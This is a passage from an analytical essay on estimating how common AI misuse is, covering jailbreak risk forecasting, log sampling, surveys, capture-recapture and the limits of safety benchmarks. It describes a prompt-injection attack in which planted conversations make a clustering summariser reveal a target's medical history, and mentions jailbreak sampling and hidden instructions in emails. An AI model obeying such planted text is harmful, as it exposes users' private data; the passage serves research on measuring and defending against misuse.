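Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 works one time in a million ($10^{-6}$), and the most dangerous in 1,000 works one time in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). Testing ten times as many prompts cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern holds, the exponent will shrink to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The most dangerous prompt in 100,000 would then work about one time in 60, far more often than any prompt in the original test.

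Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts, written by a version of Claude, that asked for instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten, which is useful for a quantity that can vary over many orders of magnitude. But they assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. A forecast from flagged WildChat prompts therefore describes what would happen with many more prompts of the kind that classifiers flag.

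Several 2026 papers address the related problem of estimating the tiny chance that a single prompt produces a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found prompts that gave a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. It avoids running that many by using importance sampling, which draws answers from an unsafe model that often writes harmful ones and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This is the same idea as oversampling the top-scoring conversations and weighting back. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) borrows methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, and separates estimating how likely rare outputs are from exploring what they look like. In October, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compared another such method with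 earlier ones on two small open models, using 1,024 samples for jailbreaks and checking the results against 10,000 ordinary samples.

None of these methods estimates how many people will try to get dangerous help. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, 1,000 attempts in a month give about a 10% chance of at least one success. With 6,770 attempts, the highest number reasonably consistent with the stratified sample above, the chance is about 49%. To narrow that range, the provider would have to read more of the conversations that looked harmless, however precisely it had measured its model's failure rate.

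### Traffic that nobody can sample

The rule of three requires a sample, so it gives no upper limit on the rate of misuse in traffic that the provider never keeps, where $n$ is zero.

Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organisations with these agreements from Clio, even for safety investigations, and included only a subset of other API traffic. Anthropic's pilot had no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also uses aggregate data from individual plans only.

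Deletion is harder to allow for, because it can depend on what the conversation was about. Suppose users delete half of all misuse conversations before the provider draws its sample, but only 5% of the others. The rate in the sample would be about half the true rate, and more sampling would not reveal the error. The provider could avoid most of this error by sampling conversations on the day they happen. Where the law and the contract allow it, the provider could also run the classifier immediately and keep only a tally of scores, but staff could not later check whether the scores were right.

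### Privacy and outside auditors

A good prevalence estimate requires a person or a model to read the conversations of people whom nobody suspects. In the worked example, staff read 5,000 low-scoring conversations, and probably all of them are innocent. Even in the top-scoring group, 4,920 of the 5,000 conversations are innocent. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes one reviewer who felt the work was like reading people's diaries, and a tiny group that could not keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages.

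Summaries meant to solve this problem can still leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, which they ran on a mix of invented medical chats and real chats from WildChat. Their attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and plants conversations similar enough for Clio to group them with the target's. Hidden instructions in the planted text then make the summariser include the target's illness in the cluster description. The attack revealed the medical history in up to 65% of the target chats, and the answers it gave were almost never wrong.

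To test this risk, Anthropic had given privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's data, and they identified nobody. Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but impractical, because it publishes the sampling period only after a study ends. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know a study's design beforehand, and that malicious users already send huge numbers of conversations.

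Random sampling makes the attack much harder. If a study samples one conversation in 400, an attacker would have to plant about 20,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would have only a one in 400 chance of being included. That supports Anthropic's view for studies of the present size. But the protection weakens as the sampled share grows, and an audit for rare misuse needs a large share. As a remedy, Anthropic intends to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will protect individuals but also hide more of the rare behaviour.

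The argument for giving outsiders access to the traffic is that nobody can currently check the companies' figures. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." The companies also decide what counts as misuse.

Outside researchers are gaining access to providers' data, though the two sides are still negotiating the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make its mental-health tests more realistic. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of both companies said they would welcome outside evaluators, and that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions.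 A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. In its pilot, Anthropic limited its own review to privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and details that could help people break its rules. These terms are narrower, although "confidential information" could cover a good deal.

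An auditor who wants only a prevalence estimate needs very little of the data that companies want to protect. The weighting formula uses three numbers for each group: the number of conversations in it, the number that staff read, and the number of cases they found. The auditor could choose the groups and the random sample, then leave the reading to the provider's staff, without seeing any user's text. To test the staff, the auditor could add fraudulent test conversations, including some polite letters about bonds, and check what share the staff recognise. This would measure how well they detect the frauds that the auditor thought of, which may be easier to spot than those real fraudsters write.

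## Surveys and overlapping lists as evidence from outside the logs

No sample of a provider's traffic contains anything from a romance scammer who runs a model on his own computer. Researchers can still interview his victims, survey the public about whether they have misused AI, or compare the lists of operations that different investigators have compiled.

Surveys and overlapping lists work best for sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people. They are much weaker for fraud and close to useless for the rarest misuse. They produce no prompts, so an evaluator can't build a test set from them. But they can show that a kind of misuse is common even if the logs contain very little of it.

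### What victims and offenders know

A victim survey can count an AI harm only if victims know that someone harmed them and that the person used AI. Most kinds of misuse fail at least one of these conditions:

| Misuse | Do victims know about it? | Do they know that AI was involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake that someone shares | Often | Often, though ordinary photo editing can look similar |
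| Sexual deepfake that its maker keeps private | Rarely | Rarely |
| Sales letter for a bond that doesn't exist | Yes, once the money is gone | Rarely |
| Malware that a model helped to write | Often, once it does damage | Almost never |
| Attack that someone plans and then abandons | Nobody to ask | Nobody to ask |

Adding the question "Did the fraudster use AI?" to a fraud survey would mostly measure what victims believe about AI. For example, someone who has just read an article about cloned voices may blame AI for a call from a human impostor.

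Offenders know what they typed, so in principle surveying them could cover every row of the table. But it is hard to get them to take part and tell the truth.

### Victims of sexual deepfakes

The largest survey of adults is from 2023, before many of today's image tools existed. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16,693 people in ten countries through the polling firm YouGov. Of these, 2.2% reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them.

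That figure depends heavily on the wording. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) first asked respondents whether anyone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way, and 8.0% said yes. They then asked those who said yes whether the material included a video, and whether the video was a deepfake. Only 1.2% of all respondents said that someone had created a deepfake video of them.

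A still picture from a "nudify" app, which uses AI to undress the person in a photograph, would count towards the 8.0% but not the 1.2%. So would a picture made by pasting a head onto another body with ordinary editing software. The share of adults with an AI-made sexual image of any kind therefore probably lay between the two figures, but the answers don't show where.

Careless answers can also greatly distort small percentages. If one respondent in 100 wrongly claimed to be a victim, nearly half of the 2.2% would be false. Men reported altered images more often than women did (9.4% compared with 6.6%), although earlier research suggests that women suffer most of this abuse. Men may be counting more pranks, or women may be less likely to find out about the images.

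For children, UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) uses a much more direct question. The UN children's agency ran the study with INTERPOL and ECPAT International, a network that campaigns against child sexual exploitation. In 2024 and 2025, the researchers asked about 9,000 internet users aged 12 to 17, in nine countries, how often in the past year someone had used AI to create fake sexual images or videos of them. They counted any answer except "never" as a yes. The average across countries was 2%, and rates ranged from 0.4% in Montenegro to 4.3% in North Macedonia. The researchers estimate that there were 1.1 million victims.

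The national totals are less reliable than they look. Each country's sample had about 1,000 children, so the estimate of 280,000 victims in Pakistan is based on the answers of roughly a dozen children. UNICEF Innocenti also warns against ranking the countries, because children in some places are more willing to disclose abuse than in others. An earlier UNICEF statement, *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026), gave a total of at least 1.2 million, but it covered 11 countries, so the lower figure in the later report is not evidence of a decline.

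The rate among American teenagers seems to be similar or a little higher. In Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), 4% of 657 teenagers (about 26) said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Thorn, a charity that works against child sexual abuse, recruited them through their parents from panels of people who volunteer for surveys. Thorn had found 6% a year earlier, but the samples differed and the numbers are small, so the drop may well be due to chance.

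Both organisations think their figures are probably too low. Children may not know that an image of them exists, and 13% of the teenagers Thorn surveyed weren't sure whether they had ever seen a deepfake nude of another young person. A victim survey is particularly likely to miss images that their makers never share. The provider of an image tool, by contrast, can see someone creating an image but usually can't see what happens to it afterwards.

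### How much these surveys add to official reports

Victims told interviewers about much abuse they had never reported. Across 21 countries and all the forms of online sexual abuse that UNICEF Innocenti measured, children reported fewer than 1% of cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline. In more than 40% of cases, they had told nobody. Adults were more likely to have reported the abuse or told someone, perhaps partly because Umbach and colleagues also counted complaints to websites and search engines. Among adult victims of any kind of image-based sexual abuse, 38.8% had made a formal report and 30.9% had told nobody.

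People's predictions about whether they would report abuse are a poor guide to whether victims do, though they would be cheaper to collect. According to Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, 62% of young people who had not been victims said they would tell a parent, but only 34% of victims had done so. An analyst who used the 62% figure to estimate the number of victims from parents' complaints would get little more than half the true number.

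There is good evidence, independent of any company's classifier, that a large amount of sexual deepfake abuse goes unrecorded. But victims seldom know which tool the offender used. Much of this abuse could come from nudify apps unconnected to any chatbot, so a text-based test set might contain none of it and still fairly represent what people ask chatbots to do.

### Asking offenders directly

Some people do admit to making deepfakes. In Thorn's latest survey, 2% of teenagers said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the charity had found the same share among 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. Among the adults Umbach and colleagues surveyed, 1.8% said they had made deepfake pornography, shared it or threatened to share it.

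That 1.8% is close to the 2.2% who reported being victims, but this is weak evidence that either figure is right. In a class of 30, one student could make images of ten classmates, so 3% of the class would be offenders and 33% victims. In 2023, 11% of the minors in Thorn's survey thought that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. That figure could be higher than 1.8% even if most offenders answer truthfully about themselves, because a whole year group may know about the same offender.

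Students who hide their AI use are a milder test case. Most of what they do isn't misuse, since it harms nobody else, but they have a reason to keep quiet about it. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) interviewed 19 computing students, who overwhelmingly described concealing their AI use from classmates and teachers. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 users (62%) said they had used a model secretly.

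Anonymity seems to help people admit misuse. In an anonymous survey reported in *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of the programming students admitted to cheating with AI. When the researchers invited 15 students to an interview, only one agreed. A fraudster has far more to lose than a student and may not trust a promise of anonymity.

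### Randomised response

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed a way to protect respondents even from the interviewer. Each respondent draws a card and keeps it hidden. In a survey about sexual deepfakes, for example, 70% of the cards could carry the statement "I have made a sexual deepfake of someone" and the other 30% "I have never made a sexual deepfake of anyone". The respondent says only whether the statement on the card is true.

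The interviewer can't tell what any individual has done but can work out the rate for the whole group. Let $p$ be the share of cards with the first statement, $\pi$ the share of respondents who have made a deepfake, and $\lambda$ the share who answer "true". Then

$$\lambda = p\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi)$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{\lambda + p - 1}{2p - 1}$$

If 32% of respondents answer "true", the estimate is (0.32 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4, or 5%.

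Of 2,000 respondents, 640 would have answered "true". About 70 of them would be people who had made a deepfake and drew the first statement, and 570 would be people who hadn't and drew the second. So about nine in ten of those who answered "true" would not have made a deepfake.

The price of this protection is a much less precise estimate. The standard error is

$$\frac{1}{2p-1}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n}}$$

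which comes to about 2.6 percentage points for 2,000 respondents, compared with 0.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The 95% range around the 5% estimate would run from zero to about 10%. To match the precision of the honest direct question, the researchers would need about 57,000 people.

Randomised response is therefore worth using only if people would otherwise lie a lot. Suppose half of those who had made a deepfake denied it when asked directly. The direct question would then give about 2.5% instead of the true 5%. With 2,000 respondents, the randomised estimate would typically be just as far from the truth, but it would be as likely to be too high as too low.

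The method also assumes that people follow the instructions, but some may refuse to answer "true" on such a subject, whatever is on their card. If one respondent in 20 did this, the share of "true" answers would fall from 32% to 30.4%, and the estimate would fall from 5% to 1%.

### A list experiment and a set of donated logs

A list experiment hides each person's answer to a sensitive question in a count. Researchers give half of the respondents three harmless statements and ask how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half get the same three plus a sensitive one. If the average count is 1.30 in the first group and 1.44 in the second, about 14% of people have presumably done the sensitive thing. *Hidden Topics* (2026) explains that this works only if people count truthfully and the extra statement doesn't change their answers to the others.

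Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used a list experiment to estimate how many paid survey workers on Prolific had used an AI tool to help complete a study. Of 504 workers asked directly, 11.3% said they had. The list experiment, with 1,996 other workers, gave an estimate of 14.2%.

The difference was not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that workers lied when asked directly. But the test was not very sensitive. The list experiment had four times as many respondents as the direct question, yet its 95% interval was wider (9.7% to 18.7%, compared with 8.7% to 14.3%). To be equally precise, it would have needed about ten times as many respondents as the direct question.

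Sehgal and colleagues also had logs to compare with the survey answers, which surveys of misuse almost always lack. A separate group of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories and their Prolific records. The researchers used a language model to check whether ChatGPT had helped with a study while the worker was doing it. By this measure, 68.4% of the donors had used it for such help at least once.

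The 68.4% applies only to the roughly 63% of survey respondents who used ChatGPT weekly. Even if none of the others had ever used AI on a study, that would be 43% of all respondents, three times the estimate from the list experiment.

Workers may have forgotten a single use, or decided that it didn't count as help. The donors may also have been unusually heavy users. Finally, the classifier may have marked some submissions wrongly. The donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each. If the classifier wrongly marked one submission in 1,000, a worker with that many would have an 83% chance of at least one false mark. The researchers checked the classifier against human labels on 100 submissions, which is too few to rule out such a small error rate.

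Surveys and logs also count different things. Most of the donors had used ChatGPT on a study at some point, but it had helped with only 1% of their submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A survey of whether people had ever used a chatbot for fraud would likewise show little about how often they had.

### Randomised answers from software

Software can randomise answers without relying on people to follow instructions. In 2014 Google researchers described RAPPOR, a system for collecting statistics from the Chrome browser, partly to detect unwanted software that changes people's homepages. Chrome randomly scrambles each answer before sending it, so Google can estimate how common a homepage is without knowing whether a particular person has it.

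RAPPOR scrambles an answer once and reuses the stored result, because if Chrome scrambled the same answer again every day, Google could average the reports and recover the true answer. It also adds new noise to each report so that the stored result can't be used to track the user.

An app for running open-weight models could do something similar. A classifier on the user's computer would check each conversation, and the app would send back a scrambled yes or no. This could give researchers some information about use on private machines, which no provider's logs cover. But a scammer could turn off the reporting or choose another app, and the classifier would still have to recognise the scam.

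Even if every computer reported honestly, the noise would hide rare misuse. Suppose a million computers each report once, with the same 70:30 odds as Warner's cards, and one in 10,000 has been used for misuse. An unscrambled count would find 100 cases. An estimate from the scrambled reports would have a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, 11 times the misuse rate. Reducing that error to a fifth of the rate would take about 3.3 billion computers.

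### An act that one person in 100,000 commits

Some of the misuse that worries people most, such as serious work on a biological weapon, must be much rarer than one person in 10,000. Suppose one adult in 100,000 has tried it. A survey of 2,000 random adults would have a 2% chance of including such a person, and one as large as the ten-country survey would have a 15% chance. Researchers would need to survey about 300,000 people for a 95% chance of including at least one.

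About three of those 300,000 respondents would really have tried it. If one in 1,000 of the others said yes by mistake or as a joke, there would also be about 300 false reports. A bigger sample would not help, because the false reports would grow in proportion to the true ones.

With Warner's cards, which protect respondents, the researchers would need to survey about 52 billion people, more than exist, to get the standard error down to half of the true rate. Asking respondents about their acquaintances would cover more people. If each of 2,000 respondents knew 500 people, the survey would cover up to a million, about ten of whom would have tried it. But people working on a biological weapon are unlikely to tell their acquaintances.

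All of this assumes that offenders are as willing as anyone else to take part, and they probably aren't. Researchers can learn more about rare offenders by looking for them where they gather, as Gressel and colleagues did when they interviewed romance scam insiders. Such interviews can show how scammers use language models, but not what share of the population scammers make up.

### Estimating a total from two lists

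Capture-recapture can estimate how many operations there are without relying on anyone to admit to one. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of the marked fish turn up in a second catch, that catch probably contains about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

In an invented example, a provider lists 120 scam operations that used its model last year. Outside investigators, working from victims' complaints and fake websites, list 80. Twelve operations are on both lists. The investigators therefore found 12 of the provider's 120, or a tenth. If they also found a tenth of all the others, their 80 operations are a tenth of the total, which must be 800:

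$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{120 \times 80}{12} = 800$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the number of operations on both. The provider and the investigators have seen 188 different operations between them, so by this estimate they have both missed another 612.

Because the overlap is only 12, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 500 to 1,500 operations. Three assumptions, if wrong, could distort the estimate more than chance does.

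*Independence* means that being on one list doesn't change an operation's chance of being on the other. Companies and investigators often share tips, which breaks this assumption. If the provider told the investigators about 18 operations they had missed, the outside list would grow to 98 and the overlap to 30. The estimate would fall from 800 to 392, although the number of operations hadn't changed. Early bans raise the estimate instead. If the provider's bans had stopped six of the shared operations before the investigators noticed them, the outside list would shrink to 74 and the overlap to six, and the estimate would rise to 1,480.

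The method also assumes *equal catchability*, meaning that no operation is easier to find than another. Suppose there are 200 clumsy operations and 2,000 careful ones. The provider finds half of the clumsy ones and 1% of the careful ones, and the investigators find 35% and 0.5%. Their lists would again have 120 and 80 entries, but about 35 operations would be on both, nearly all of them clumsy. The estimate would be about 274, when the true total is 2,200. Operations that neither side could find would not affect the estimate.

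*Correct matching* means recognising that two entries refer to the same operation. If the provider and the investigators use different names for six of the 12 shared operations, and nobody notices, the estimate doubles to 1,600.

### The estimate of modern slavery in Britain

The British government used a version of this method to estimate the extent of modern slavery, whose victims are very hard to find. In 2014 Bernard Silverman, the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, estimated that the UK had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims in 2013. The authorities knew of 2,744. Their names came from sources including police forces, local councils, charities and the public, which Silverman combined into five lists.

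With more than two lists, a statistician can relax the assumption that the lists are independent. If the police often refer victims to charities, for example, the police and charity lists will overlap more than their overlaps with the other lists would suggest, and a statistical model can allow for this. With five lists, there are 31 possible combinations of lists that a known victim can be on. The statistician fits a model to the number of victims in each combination and uses it to predict how many victims are on no list.

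The method is weak because different models can fit the known counts about equally well and give different estimates of the missing one. The British data made this worse because fewer than one victim in ten was on more than one list, so much of the estimate depended on a few small overlaps. In *On the Unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2019), Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues criticised the estimate and argued that the method's assumptions are hard to defend for modern slavery.

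Their doubts seem reasonable. Agencies refer victims to each other, and a person whom traffickers keep locked in a house may have almost no chance of appearing on any list. More data of the same kind would fix neither problem. The authorities had still very likely missed a lot of victims, and the estimate was a useful reminder of that. But the range of 10,000 to 13,000 is more precise than the data can support.

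### What it would take to match lists of AI misuse

The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed all come from Anthropic's own bans. Researchers would need another list of AI misuse cases before they could measure overlap.

The lists would also need identifiers in common. A provider typically knows a user's email address, payment card, internet address and prompts. Outside investigators are more likely to know the domain name of a fake website, the phone number a scammer gave a victim, or the cryptocurrency wallet that received the money. They and the provider could match an operation if the scammer had pasted the wallet address or domain name into a prompt, but many scammers would have no reason to do that. The provider and the investigators would also have to agree on a time period and what counts as one operation.

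Privacy is probably a smaller obstacle, because cryptographic methods known as private set intersection let two organisations find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

The hardest problem is deciding which operations belong on the outside list. To estimate how many operations used a provider's model, the investigators must leave out those that didn't, but they, like the victims, usually can't tell which ones those are. Suppose 30 of their 80 scams involved no AI, or another company's model. Those 30 could never appear on the provider's list, and leaving them out would lower the estimate from 800 to 120 × 50 / 12, or 500.

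Investigators can avoid this problem when use of the model leaves a trace. Cisco Talos found that some attackers' exposed files include logs from a named coding assistant, so those attackers could be matched to that assistant's provider. The resulting estimate would cover only careless users of one company's coding tool, but that is more than anyone can get from the provider's bans alone.

### Why damage totals can't settle the question

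Misuse is difficult to count, and the harm it causes is also difficult to measure. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried to establish a baseline for judging whether harm rises as models improve. They reviewed 27 estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime, including online fraud. The estimates ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions.

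Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year. It consists of roughly $200 billion that individuals lose directly, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses, and $100 billion that organisations spend on defence. The individual losses come from an American survey and the business costs from a British one, both scaled up to the whole world. Their 90% interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

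A 20% rise would add $100 billion, enough to reach the level of damage at which some AI companies say they would need stronger safeguards. But Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete and ambiguous to detect such AI-driven increases directly.

The width of the interval is only part of the reason. A survey could still reveal a trend if it missed the same share of losses every year, but people's willingness to report cybercrime changes, and so do the definitions.

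Losses are also very uneven, so a few answers can determine a survey's total. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research pointed out in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that one person who reports a $50,000 loss in a survey of 1,000 people can add $10 billion to a national estimate. If the next year's sample happened to include two such people, the estimate would rise by another $10 billion even if crime had not changed.

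Even a real rise would not show that AI had caused it. Cybercrime can grow because more people bank online or because criminals find a new way to launder money. AI also helps defenders, so losses could stay flat while attackers and defenders both used it heavily. The $500 billion also includes spending on defence, so the total would rise if companies bought more security software, even if attacks became less successful.

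Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest looking for more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malware samples, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the labour market for fraud. Labour market changes may be the most promising sign for romance scams, where most of the work is conversation. If scam companies started hiring far fewer people for that work while victims' losses stayed the same, that would be fairly strong evidence that the companies had replaced those workers with models.

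## What an unrepresentative test set can still show

Surveys and overlapping lists may reveal something about misuse, but evaluators still have to test models on prompts they can collect or write. These test sets can still be useful even though their prompts don't represent actual misuse.

An unrepresentative test set is of little use for estimating how often models fail across all misuse. It can still help compare models, and it usually helps find dangerous failures.

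### How wrong a failure rate can be

Suppose a model gives harmful help on 2% of the prompts in a test set. Some misuse is unlike anything in the set, and the model might refuse all of it or help with all of it. Let $f$ be the failure rate on the test set and $h$ the share of misuse that is unlike anything in the set. If the set represents the remaining misuse well, the overall failure rate lies between

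$$(1-h)f \quad \text{and} \quad (1-h)f + h$$

With $f$ at 2% and $h$ at 60%, the range is 0.8% to 60.8%. The range is always $h$ wide, so adding prompts of the same kinds doesn't narrow it.

Economists call this approach partial identification. They report every answer the data allow, instead of adding assumptions until only one is left. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) apply it to a different problem: estimating how common something is from language models' labels when the true labels are unknown. If the models' errors can depend on each other in any way, the labels alone allow any answer from 0% to 100%. So when several models agree that a letter is harmless, their agreement is weak evidence if they could all make the same mistake.

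An ordinary confidence interval would not reflect the problem. With 5,000 prompts, the 95% interval around a rate of 2% runs from about 1.6% to 2.4%. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all items similar to those in the benchmark. An interval for either one does not account for misuse that is unlike the benchmark's items.

A skewed test set can show that a model is unsafe much more easily than it can show that a model is safe. If the model had failed on half of the test prompts, its overall failure rate would be at least 20%, even if it refused everything in the untested 60%.

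Evaluators can narrow the range by assuming that the untested misuse is at least as hard to refuse as the tested misuse, which is plausible for disguised requests. This raises the lower limit from 0.8% to 2% but leaves the upper limit at 60.8%. They also have to guess $h$, because they can't measure how much of this misuse there is from logs that lack it.

### Reweighting by category

If a test set has too much of one kind of misuse, evaluators can change the weights. In the earlier example of harassment and fraud, giving fraud its true share of 80% raised the failure rate from about 12% to 25%. In general,

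$$\text{reweighted rate} = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

where $f_k$ is the failure rate in category $k$ and $w_k$ is that category's share of actual misuse.

As in that example, the weighted result is right only if the prompts in each category are as hard for the model as the ones missing from the set. Evaluators could split fraud into blunt and disguised requests, but they would then need to know the share of each. Weighting also can't correct for a category that has no prompts in the set.

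Small categories are also a problem. If a set has 20 fraud prompts and fraud gets 40% of the weight, one extra failure on a fraud prompt raises the overall rate by two percentage points.

Yu and colleagues weight each category by how common it is in WildChat, but two of the four results in their table don't match their formula. The refusal rates and prevalences they list give about 1,500 failures per million queries for violence and extremism and about 9,000 for sexual content, but the table lists 11,500 and 1,200, respectively. The printed figures therefore rank violence and extremism first, while the formula ranks sexual content first by a factor of almost six. Even the corrected ranking depends on WildChat's unusually large share of sexual requests.

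### When a ranking reverses

Comparing two models on the same prompts avoids some of these problems, because both face the same skewed mix. But the mix can still decide which one wins, as it did with the blatant and subtle fraud prompts earlier:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on overt misuse | 1% | 5% |
| Failure rate on concealed misuse | 30% | 10% |
| Overall, if 95% of prompts are overt | 2.45% | 5.25% |
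| Overall, if half of prompts are overt | 15.5% | 7.5% |

The two models tie when one-sixth of the misuse is concealed. Evaluators can therefore choose between them without knowing the true share, as long as they have good reason to think it is above or below one-sixth. If one model did better on both concealed and unconcealed misuse, it would rank higher whatever the mix. Readers can check for this if evaluators report results by category instead of as a single score.

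*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) extends the idea from two categories to a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. It measures how much of a benchmark's weight would have to move along the scale, and how far, to match a target mix. Suppose overt prompts sit at 0.2 and concealed ones at 0.8. Changing a set from 95% overt to 50% overt moves 45% of the weight by 0.6, a distance of 0.27. The paper proves that this distance controls how distorted the scores are and how stable the ranking is. However, calculating the distance requires a target mix, and nobody knows that mix for misuse.

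Model rankings do reverse in practice. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of pairs among 15 models changed order between science questions and questions about art and sport. Those questions test ability, but something similar happened in a test of child safety.

In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise early signs of danger to children, such as a request for a message that would move a child off a monitored platform. They also ran five of the models on Safe-Child-LLM, an older set that mostly measures refusals of openly harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first on CAREBench to third on the older set, while GPT-5.4 rose from fifth to second. Four of the ten pairs of models changed order between the two sets.

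Openness may not be the whole explanation, because a third of CAREBench's risk categories concern children's own use of chatbots, which isn't misuse, and the two sets have different graders. But a developer choosing between those two models would pick a different one depending on which test they used, even though both tests are presented as covering child safety.

A test labelled "safety" may not cover misuse at all. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks for models that use tools. The pressure to do harm comes mainly from the user in only four of them. In 13, it comes from the model's surroundings, such as instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. A model that refuses a malicious user may still follow those hidden instructions, so its ranking on one kind of test is weak evidence of its ranking on the other.

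Large differences between models are more likely than small ones to remain when the test set changes. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* ranked six models using 12 versions of a judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models almost never changed rank, and most reversals were among the middle four. The study varied the judge's instructions and not the prompts, so it doesn't show that a large gap would remain if the prompts changed from overt to concealed misuse. It is still a good reason to distrust rankings of models with nearly equal scores.

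### Rare misuse with grave consequences

So far every failure has counted equally. Criminologists have long complained about totals that do this. Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud (2016) note in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* that the UK recorded 308,325 shop thefts and 551 murders in 2012–13, so a 0.2% fall in shop theft would have reduced total crime more than the end of all murder.

Their index multiplies the number of crimes of each type by the days in prison that sentencing guidelines recommend as a starting point. The results can be very different from a plain count. In one study that Sherman and colleagues cite, 1.77% of the roughly 25,000 couples who came to the attention of Suffolk police over six years accounted for 80% of the harm.

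A similar calculation for AI multiplies the number of attempts by the failure rate and by the harm each failure causes. Suppose users make 10,000 attempts at harassment, the model helps with 5%, and each success hurts one person. That makes 500 victims. Suppose also that one user asks for help with a pathogen. The model has a 10% chance of helping, and its help has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that hurts a million people. The expected number of victims is 1,000, twice as many as from the harassment.

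The second estimate is very sensitive to the assumed chance of an attack. If that chance is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the expected number of victims falls from 1,000 to ten. In a milder example, Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright failures would cost a medium-sized platform about $10,000 a year, based on average damages of about $31,600 per case. With damages of $2.9 million, at the high end of their range, the same failure rate would cost about 90 times as much.

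But evaluators don't need any of these guesses to test whether a model will comply with a dangerous request. If it does, the developer has a problem to fix, even if no such request appears in any log. Waiting for one to appear would mean waiting until somebody had tried it where researchers could see. So a test set should include rare, serious misuse, though including it is no evidence that anyone is attempting it.

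Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify their levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

One reasonable objection is that people can imagine grave misuse without limit. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point to a decade of research on images subtly altered to fool image classifiers. They found no documented case in which attackers used the most studied technique to cause harm in a deployed system, although thousands of papers discuss it. Attackers more often did something simple, such as wearing a mask. A test set should therefore include an imagined misuse only if it has a credible route to harm, and people who know the field can best judge whether it does.

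### Prompts written by experts

Experts can also write prompts for ordinary crimes that are often missing from logs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did this for fraud. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with law enforcement and policy experts on three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to trick staff into sending money.

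For each crime, the researchers imagined an amateur, a technically skilled individual and an organised group. They divided the crimes into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote an opening request and a follow-up for each stage. A model therefore received 12 prompts in a row. They fixed the prompts beforehand, so the model's answers didn't affect later prompts.

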